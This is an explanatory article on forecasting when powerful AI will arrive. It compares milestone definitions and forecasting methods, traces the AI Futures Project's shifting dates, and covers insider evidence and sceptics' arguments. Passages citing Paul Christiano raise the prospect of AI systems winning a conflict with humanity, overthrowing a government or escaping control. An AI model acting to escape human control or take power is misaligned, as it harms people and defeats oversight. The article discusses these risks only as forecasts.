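# When powerful AI could be built and run at scale, and how much to trust insiders' forecasts

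## What the forecasts are about and how they are made

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Most of the public argument is about when AI systems will match or outdo human experts across most intellectual work. Forecasters' dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Many of the earliest dates come from people at the companies that build the systems, above all OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects what he calls "powerful AI", meaning AI that outdoes top human experts in most fields, works alone for long periods and can run in very many copies.

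The copies matter because "when" can mean the date a developer first has a system that can do the work, or the later date when enough copies are running, at a price somebody will pay, for the work to make a difference. If a system equalled the best chemists but needed a whole data centre to run a single copy, chemistry would go on much as before. The gap between the two dates depends on chips, electricity and money, and on how quickly people find uses for the copies. Some writers forecast other events, and a forecast of one event is a poor answer to a question about another. The blog thezvi lists several, including the first effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of things.

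### The milestones

Amodei's description sets no test for when it has been met, so forecasters have written milestones that are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political events. A series of surveys of AI researchers, including AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), uses high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as its milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, set out three more in its *AI Futures Model* (2025): the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the Top-Expert-Dominating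 AI (TED-AI).

| Milestone | What it demands | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Better than top human experts in most fields; works alone for long periods; can run in very many copies | A test that would settle whether it has arrived |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, for LEAP) | On sale; beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks; costs at most five times the equivalent human labour | Physical work; the top tenth of each profession; the number of copies |
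| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Whether anyone puts the machines to use |
| AC (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding; the AI coders use 5% of the company's computing power | The choice of what to research; all work other than coding |
| SAR (AI Futures Project) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI; qualifies as an AC and uses a further 1% of computing power for research decisions | All work outside AI research |
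| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States | Physical work; doing all those jobs at the same time |

A SAR differs from an AC in having "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. An AC can write all the code but may still need people to decide which code is worth writing. For both milestones, the AI Futures Project imagines the system placed in a present-day company, so the standard of comparison doesn't change as companies reorganise around AI.

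Several of the definitions set a condition on price or scale, so forecasts that use them date a point somewhere between the first working system and a large AI workforce. LEAP's AGI is allowed to cost five times as much as a human, while HLMI must be cheaper than one. Two panels with the same beliefs about AI's abilities would therefore give HLMI the later date because of price alone, even without counting the physical tasks it includes. A TED-AI must be able to do 95% of remote jobs, but it only has to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project added that allowance because there might not be enough computing power to run more copies.

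People tend to drop such clauses when they repeat a definition. A footnote on the Forecasting Research Institute's own page describes its AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile and has no price limit. In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, HLMI means doing every task better "or" more cheaply than humans, but the survey's milestone requires both. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, himself shortens TED-AI to AI that can automate all white-collar work. Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of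 every occupation being fully automated only by 2116. 80,000 Hours finds the gap hard to explain, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

### Why one year misleads

A careful forecast is a probability distribution instead of a single year. Its probabilities add up to 100% and cover every date when powerful AI might arrive, as well as the possibility that it never does. Suppose that at the end of 2026 somebody gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2033, and a 20% chance of arriving after 2060 or not at all. That implies a 40% chance for the six years from 2028 to 2033 and a 30% chance for the 27 years from 2034 to 2060.

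The median is the year by which the running total reaches one half, here 2033. The mode is the single most probable year. If the 40% is spread evenly over its six years, each gets a little under 7%, and each year after 2033 gets about 1%, so the mode is 2027, with 10%. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 90% chance that the event won't happen that year. Three newspapers could report this forecast as "2027", "2033" and "a one in five chance of waiting beyond 2060", and their readers would think that three forecasters disagreed.

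This happened with *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to a Guardian report relayed in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, 2027 was a "most likely" year, and other members of the team had later dates in mind. The AI Futures Project later recorded that Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder, the scenario's main coding milestone, was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author helped write the scenario, announced it in *Introducing AI 2027*, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". When the group moved its dates later at the end of 2025, the change looked from outside like a retreat from 2027, although neither man's median had been 2027.

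Real distributions are as lopsided as the invented one. In December 2025, Lifland gave his 10th percentile as the middle of 2027, his median as the middle of 2032 and his 90th percentile as 2085. The late tail is long because faster progress can bring the milestone forward only so far, whereas an unforeseen obstacle can delay it by decades.

Many published dates are also conditional forecasts: they hold only if something else is true. LEAP's question has two steps. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then asked for the year on the assumption that they do. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the date by which experts give AGI even odds has dropped the assumption. Half of 80% is 40%, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the running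 total passes one half some years later. (The multiplication treats the panel's medians as the beliefs of one person, which is only roughly right.)

Grace and colleagues set a different condition, that science continues undisrupted. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecasts of November 2026, which thezvi reproduces. This assumption matters because Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow its work, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the companies or governments acted on his call, a later arrival of powerful AI would not count against the forecasts.

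### Four families of method

The simplest way to forecast a date is to extrapolate a measured trend. The best-known trend is in the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures it on software tasks. Others use a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model so that the series can continue after models have mastered the easier tests. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The forecaster must also decide what value corresponds to the milestone, and that is largely a guess. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thinks an AC needs, at 80% success, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles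 every four months, as he assumes, that revision moves a plain exponential forecast about six months earlier without any new measurement. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to question whether benchmark tasks resemble work at all.

A second group of forecasters models the inputs to AI research. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020 is the standard example, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains its logic. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level ability, using the human brain as a guide, and asked when developers would have that much. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the relevant quantity is effective compute: physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains of better algorithms. If physical compute grows fourfold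 a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. To go from the 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3 in 2020 to an assumed requirement of 10³⁰ then takes about six and a half years:

log(10³⁰ / 10²³) ÷ log(12) = 7 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 6.5

The growth rates and the requirement here are invented, but the calculation shows which assumptions such models are sensitive to. A requirement a thousand times larger adds less than three years. If effective compute instead grows only fourfold a year, the wait is nearly twelve years. Later models, beginning with Tom Davidson's, add a loop in which AI does part of the research and so raises the growth rate. The AI Futures Project combines this approach with trend extrapolation by using the time horizon to set how much effective compute an AC requires (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

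Expert surveys ask people who know the technology for their forecasts, without using an explicit model. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Each answer about timing consists of three pairs of a year and a probability, as Tom Adamczewski (2024) describes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* An analyst has to fit a continuous curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. People gave markedly different answers depending on whether the survey fixed the years and asked for probabilities or the reverse. This is one reason the AI Futures Project doubts that most respondents had thought much about the subject, and publishing papers on AI is a different skill from predicting how the field will develop.

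The remaining method is to pool estimates from people who are good at forecasting, whatever their field. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has nearly 2,000 responses to its AGI question. On prediction markets such as Manifold, traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as the probability. Pooling cancels some individual error, and anyone can check the forecasters' records. But those records come mostly from forecasts of political and economic events a few months away, and 80,000 Hours points out that the skill may not carry over to something novel and distant. It also objects that the Metaculus definition of AGI requires robotic abilities but not the ability to carry out long, independent projects. LEAP combines this method with the survey method, since experts and superforecasters answer the same questions.

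### Faster workers and faster progress

Forecasters of every kind now argue over how much AI already speeds up its own development, and some confuse two measures. Labour uplift is how much more productive a worker is with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast a developer's models gain capability. METR reported both for Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Staff who used the company's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Scores on the AECI had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate.

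Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the figure of 12 as very weak evidence, because it came from casual polls on the company's chat system and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Yet the two numbers would be compatible even if the staff were exactly right. Suppose a project takes ten months, with people working for five and waiting for five while experiments run on the company's chips. If the people become 12 times as fast, their work takes less than half a month, but the waiting still takes five. The project then takes about 5.4 months, so the company moves 1.85 times as fast. With infinitely productive staff, it would still take five months. The even split is invented, but any forecast based on labour uplift has to account for this kind of limit. Research also tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out,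 so a lasting doubling of research effort need not mean a lasting doubling of pace. The AI Futures Project found that its 2025 model had not properly accounted for this.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is anyone with access to a developer's non-public data, models or plans, including employees, executives and outside reviewers who see such material under an agreement. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the November report, and Anthropic has said it is giving six of the group's staff "employee-like" access, as Mother Jones noted in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They take no salary from Anthropic, but they count as insiders for weighing forecasts because they have seen non-public material. It is not always clear who is an insider. Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 but wrote in December 2025 that he had "some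 private info" which inclined him towards shorter timelines.

Insiders forecast with the same four methods as everyone else but use different data, and the data that would best settle the argument about timing are now largely private. Developers train and use models months before releasing them, or never release them. Infobae reports that Anthropic had given a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models that the public has not seen. It is even harder for outsiders to see what those models contribute to research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, predicts that this automation will happen almost entirely out of public view.

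Letting reviewers in solves only part of the problem. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts in a statement printed by ETV Bharat, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Readers cannot repeat the calculation, so they have to judge the people who did it, including what they saw and what they stand to gain from being believed.

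Researchers at AI companies, some of whom the AI Futures Project respects, kept saying that automated AI research would come sooner than the group expected. The group gave these claims a little weight, noting that many other researchers expect later dates. It gave them some weight because, if nobody at the companies thought an AC possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to expect none by then.

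## The view that AI research will be automated in 2027 or 2028

The people who forecast the earliest dates for powerful AI expect models to take over most of the research at AI companies within a year or two. Each generation of models would then help build the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) compares it to a 3D printer that can print itself a finer print head without any outside technology.

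Research also gets harder as a field advances, so the loop may not speed up. Suppose a company spends six months developing better algorithms that double the output of the AI systems doing its research. If each further doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the next takes four and a half months and the one after that less than three and a half. If each needs two and a half times as much, the next takes seven and a half months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. These numbers are invented, but people who expect an "intelligence explosion" assume that real AI research is more like the faster case.

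The standard objection is that automating researchers would leave other bottlenecks in place. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes two of them in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI's improvement, and regulations and the time it takes to build factories to slow its effect on the economy, so that the change would take decades. The reply in defence of *AI 2027* is that cleverer researchers get more out of the same chips. About half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and companies added no chips, AI overall would still improve five times as fast as it used to. The assumption of a tenfold speedup is the weak point, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use the same scarce chips.

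Supporters also point out that AI already does a growing part of the work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, though it added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled has persuaded more people than any other evidence. According to the newsletter post *2027*, Sundar Pichai said on Alphabet's earnings call of 28 October that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected more of this over the next twelve months.

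### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model uses this argument to forecast dates. It builds on Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2023 model. Both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, as Alexander wrote in a retrospective quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at the rate they expected and about two at the actual rate. Alexander traces Cotra's figure mainly to one paper about a single image-recognition task.

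The AI Futures Project published its own model on 31 December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages: AI automates coding, then research taste, and then the intelligence explosion follows. Effective compute drives all three. The group converts it into a score on Epoch's capabilities index by assuming that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the group put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

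The AI Futures Project at first used only the time horizon to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder (AC) requires. By August it was openly unhappy with this method, writing that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how far the horizon trend will bend upwards, and the assumption made about this can by itself move the forecast date a great deal. So the group added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

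Coding uplift is labour uplift for software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors track uplift minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. That gives

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months,

or about May 2028. The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, from a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same formula gives 44 months and a date in 2030.

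The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift was 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, which would mean that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. But the earlier number is a median from a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may reflect the change of measure. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months, after correcting for an unusually strong model and partly deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the true figure was longer.

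For revenue, the authors fit a curve to the leading AI developer's sales, which have grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guess what a company would be earning when it first had an AC, and read the matching index score off the curve. At 15 points a year, sales would grow tenfold annually, but the authors expect this to slow and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold. They admit that sales also depend on things other than ability, such as how much of its computing power a company reserves for customers.

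All three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because the same few people chose the parameters for each method. They concede that they may have unknowingly favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled his uplift figures.

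Once the model has a level for the AC, it has to work out what automated coding does for research. Coding labour and computing power together produce experiments, and the authors combine them with a formula from economics known as constant elasticity of substitution:

experiments = [α·Lᵖ + (1 − α)·Cᵖ]^(1/p)

L is labour, C is computing power, α sets their relative importance, and p sets how easily one can replace the other. With α = 0.5 and p = −1, the formula reproduces the 1.85-fold speed-up of the ten-month project described earlier. No one knows whether it holds for the enormous amounts of labour in an automated company. A superhuman researcher might, for instance, learn to run each experiment with much less computing power.

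Research taste then determines how much the company learns from its experiments. The model measures taste in units of the gap between a median and a top human researcher. Lifland now assumes that the top researcher learns four times as much from the same experiments. He used 3.7 until P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, shared results suggesting faster progress. The model extends this scale beyond the human range. If researchers three standard deviations above the median are 3.7 times as good, a system nine standard deviations above it is 3.7³, or about 50, times as good. No human is near that level, so there is nothing to check the figure against.

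Better experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste, and the loop repeats. In August the authors added a delay to this loop, because a company has to train a model before it can benefit from most new algorithms. The change made very fast explosions less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, still worried about delays that the forecasting model leaves out, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the AC and AI that beats top experts at everything. Lifland instead adjusted toward faster progress, because the model ignores how AI could help design and make chips.

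### How the group's dates have moved

According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when work on *AI 2027* began in the summer of 2024, and 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The table gives the later medians of the group's two longest-serving forecasters.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
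| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR around the end of 2028 | SAR around 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The rows don't all use the same milestone. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required a superhuman coder to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, which Lifland considers a somewhat harder test than the AC. The August and November rows both give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), so the change between them is the most direct comparison. It is also the largest change in Lifland's forecasts.

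The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group explained that it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The authors' own medians moved less, partly because Lifland had already added more than a year to the old model's date for the superhuman coder, December 2028, to allow for whatever the model might have missed.

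In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates about a year and a half earlier. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. The AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo's lower horizon requirement moved his date even earlier. The AI Futures Project also noted that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release, which suggested that the gains on tests were partly reflected in real use.

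The update of 16 August 2026 changed the methods more than the dates. Kokotajlo set his AC forecast one month earlier than the model's. Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, and lowered the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The group also discovered that some members had allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, while others had assumed that nobody would. All their forecasts from then on assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible, so small differences between the earlier and later rows of the table may reflect this decision.

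### The November 2026 update

Five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They had worked quickly and warned of possible errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion. From METR's figures, they estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They consider this speedup very large because, in the ten-month project, people would have to become nearly six times as productive to achieve it. The estimate also contradicted the assumption behind the later dates they had forecast in December, which was that AI would help research little until it had fully automated coding.

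They then estimated the SAR's date in several ways. Of the simple calculations, they rely most on one that extrapolates the trend in research taste. It starts from an estimate of current models' taste and assumes that taste keeps improving at the recent, faster pace, without further acceleration. This gives a date of July or September 2027 for the SAR, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters.

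Extending the trend in self-reported labour uplift gives a later date, the middle of 2028. The authors think this could be too early, because Anthropic's staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, or too late, because an exponential curve may rise too slowly for the last stretch, when few tasks still need a person.

Anthropic has also published a graph of how much of its research and development is at each of several levels of automation. If those trends continue, they lead to a SAR in late 2027. Like the lines for taste and uplift, this extrapolation leaves out any speedup from further automation.

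The remaining trend connects uplift to the capabilities index. If each index point multiplied uplift by the same factor, a steady rise in the index would produce exponential growth in uplift. The authors infer that the factor itself has been growing. If it rose from 1.05 to 1.15, for example, a ten-point gain that once multiplied uplift by 1.6 would now multiply it by 4. Extending the factor's growth in a straight line gives a SAR in December 2027 if the staff's reports of their own uplift are accurate. If the whole speed-up came in the past year, the factor must have grown faster, and the same method gives July 2027.

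Two further estimates include the feedback loop. A small model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software can sustain an explosion without more chips. That would put the SAR somewhere in 2027. For the second estimate, the group ran its own model many times with different plausible parameters and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median SAR date in those runs was February 2027. The AI in these runs tends to start with better research taste than the simple calculation assumes, about that of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median date moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the remaining runs.

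The February date deserves the least weight. Fewer than 4% of the runs in even Kokotajlo's August forecast had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so the filter keeps unusual runs of a model that had just missed something important. The forecasters had not worked out why. If the model's structure is wrong, a run can match the November speed-up by chance and still predict 2027 poorly. The other methods give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from one company, and several use METR's estimate or the staff's opinion of their own productivity. An error in those inputs would move several dates together.

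The authors' probabilities that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Like the SAR dates, these forecasts are conditional on no deliberate slowdown, but the authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think the companies are on track to make a SAR safe. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Amodei has followed his September call with a second essay, which sets out a five-part plan for legislation.

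Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, accepts most of the argument but gives later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His reason is that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates greatly change when it reaches a given point, and the measurements so far are noisy.

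### What people at the companies expect

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. More recent forecasts by these leaders and their staff concern several different milestones.

Amodei calls powerful AI "a country of geniuses in a data center". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a February 2026 interview in which Amodei gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and said he expected it within a few, possibly in 2026. His main doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, since developers can train models most directly where they can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

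Clark wrote on 26 May 2026 that an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, possibly sooner. He had given a similar date, 2028, in a lecture six days earlier, according to an attendee's *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026). OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. A company may set a target that it expects to miss, so this date is not necessarily a forecast. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, gave a personal forecast that AI will match or beat the best experts in almost every profession by the end of 2027, in an interview reported in People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*.

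Paul Christiano's change of mind has attracted more attention because he used to expect slower progress. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, leads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Years earlier, in the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel summed up Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By October 2026, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano saw a real chance that within six to 18 months humanity would struggle to win a conflict with its AI systems. In November he told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast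 With Paul Christiano*).

Christiano's estimate of a third is close to the lowest of the AI Futures figures for TED-AI, and it was for more powerful AI, capable of overthrowing a government. It also leaves a two-in-three chance that no such system appears within the year, even at full speed.

Christiano explained his reasons in three public lectures in Toronto that month. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, says in the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that Christiano and many other experts expect AI research to speed up dramatically in 2027 and 2028. Much of Christiano's argument rests on mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more progress in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. He argued that machine learning resembles mathematics, so the same could happen there. He accepted that machine learning is messier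 and depends more on computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention from AI companies, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

He also cited a test by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and now do about 40%. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% two months before the lectures to about two thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence. Like the AI Futures Project, he relied partly on METR's visit to Anthropic, so their forecasts are not independent.

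His estimates of danger rose over the same period. In September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year, and in November he said the risk looked more like 10% than 1%. The risk depends on how people respond to AI as well as on when it arrives, so these estimates aren't forecasts of timing.

Christiano's expectation of very capable AI doesn't depend entirely on AI speeding up AI research. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years, and BetaKit reports that he thinks the world could by then have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, if the trend since 2018 continues. His date for such systems is therefore around 2030 even without that speedup.

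## The view that it will take until the 2030s

Some people accept that AI already does a good part of AI research but still expect powerful AI only in the 2030s. They tend to think that AI research is easier to automate than most other work, or that recent progress depends on resources that companies can't keep expanding. Many of them take the dangers seriously. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that even in the AI safety community, most people thought extreme risks were a few years away, not a few months.

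Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, at first endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic in an explainer, but grew less comfortable with that position. He explained why on 22 November in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He was responding to the AI Futures Project, whose forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) he treats as a forecast of superintelligence. His arguments count against 2027 in particular, and would fit 2029 as well as 2035.

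### From AI research to everything else

In the AI Futures Project's forecast, companies first build a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which then improves AI until it reaches TED-AI. The group's model treats the second step as more AI research of the same kind, so any sign that a SAR is close is also a sign that TED-AI is close. Tadepalli points out that people who expect later dates usually reject this link. A SAR would be able to train models, but to train a good negotiator it might need records of real negotiations and some way to tell which ones went well. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives people who always expected the second step to be slow no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

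Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has a more developed version of the argument. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he credits recent leaps in mathematics and coding to a training loop. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever worked. This requires a quick and cheap check, which most work doesn't have. To learn to run a profitable café this way, Ord says, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Even if a company could run a thousand cafés at once, for a year each, that would take a century.

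The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expected a slower transition until the autumn of 2026, now gives the best reply to this argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion published on 24 November, Patel (2026) accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. But he thinks AI research offers plenty of results that a computer can check, including some that reflect general ability. Researchers can test how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

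He also argues that better learning methods tend to prove useful well beyond the task that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6 (2026). GPT-6 still can't edit his videos, but it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did, and he expects another advance of that size to produce systems as generally capable as people.

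One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is turning a vague goal into something measurable and gathering data that makes the measure hard to cheat. Patel agrees that data matters a lot. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the public datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, so a SAR presumably could too. The findings apply less to jobs in which nobody has recorded what good work looks like, which are the jobs the objection is about.

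Ord has another argument that would hold even if Patel were right about intelligence. He compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who may have more raw ability than anyone in the firm but lacks experience and other people's trust. To run Apple or be a partner in a law firm, it helps to have lived through conflicts, mistakes and business cycles. Ord thinks a superintelligence might catch up with senior staff within six months in some jobs but need as long as 20 years in others. Many copies could pool what they learn, and simulations could help, but the copies still couldn't gain experience of events that haven't happened yet.

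How much this delays powerful AI depends on the definition. TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it would need most of this experience. A system could be dangerous much earlier, since designing a weapon doesn't require the skills of a competent law partner.

### Computing power as a rival explanation

Tadepalli also doubts how much of Anthropic's recent speed-up came from AI. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed about 80%. METR had found that faster growth in the computing power used to train models explained little of the speed-up, but it did not rule out the computing power used for experiments. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculated that if experimental computing power grew at twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. He thinks growth above the trend is extremely likely, because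 a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. He therefore expects the extra computing power to have mattered about as much as AI's help.

If he is right, part of the speed-up may not last, because a company that moves chips from other uses into research eventually runs out of chips to move. The whole industry faces a similar limit. AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), partly because chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI. Further growth depends more on building new factories. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 as one reason AGI might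 come late, since better algorithms may depend on chips more than he had assumed.

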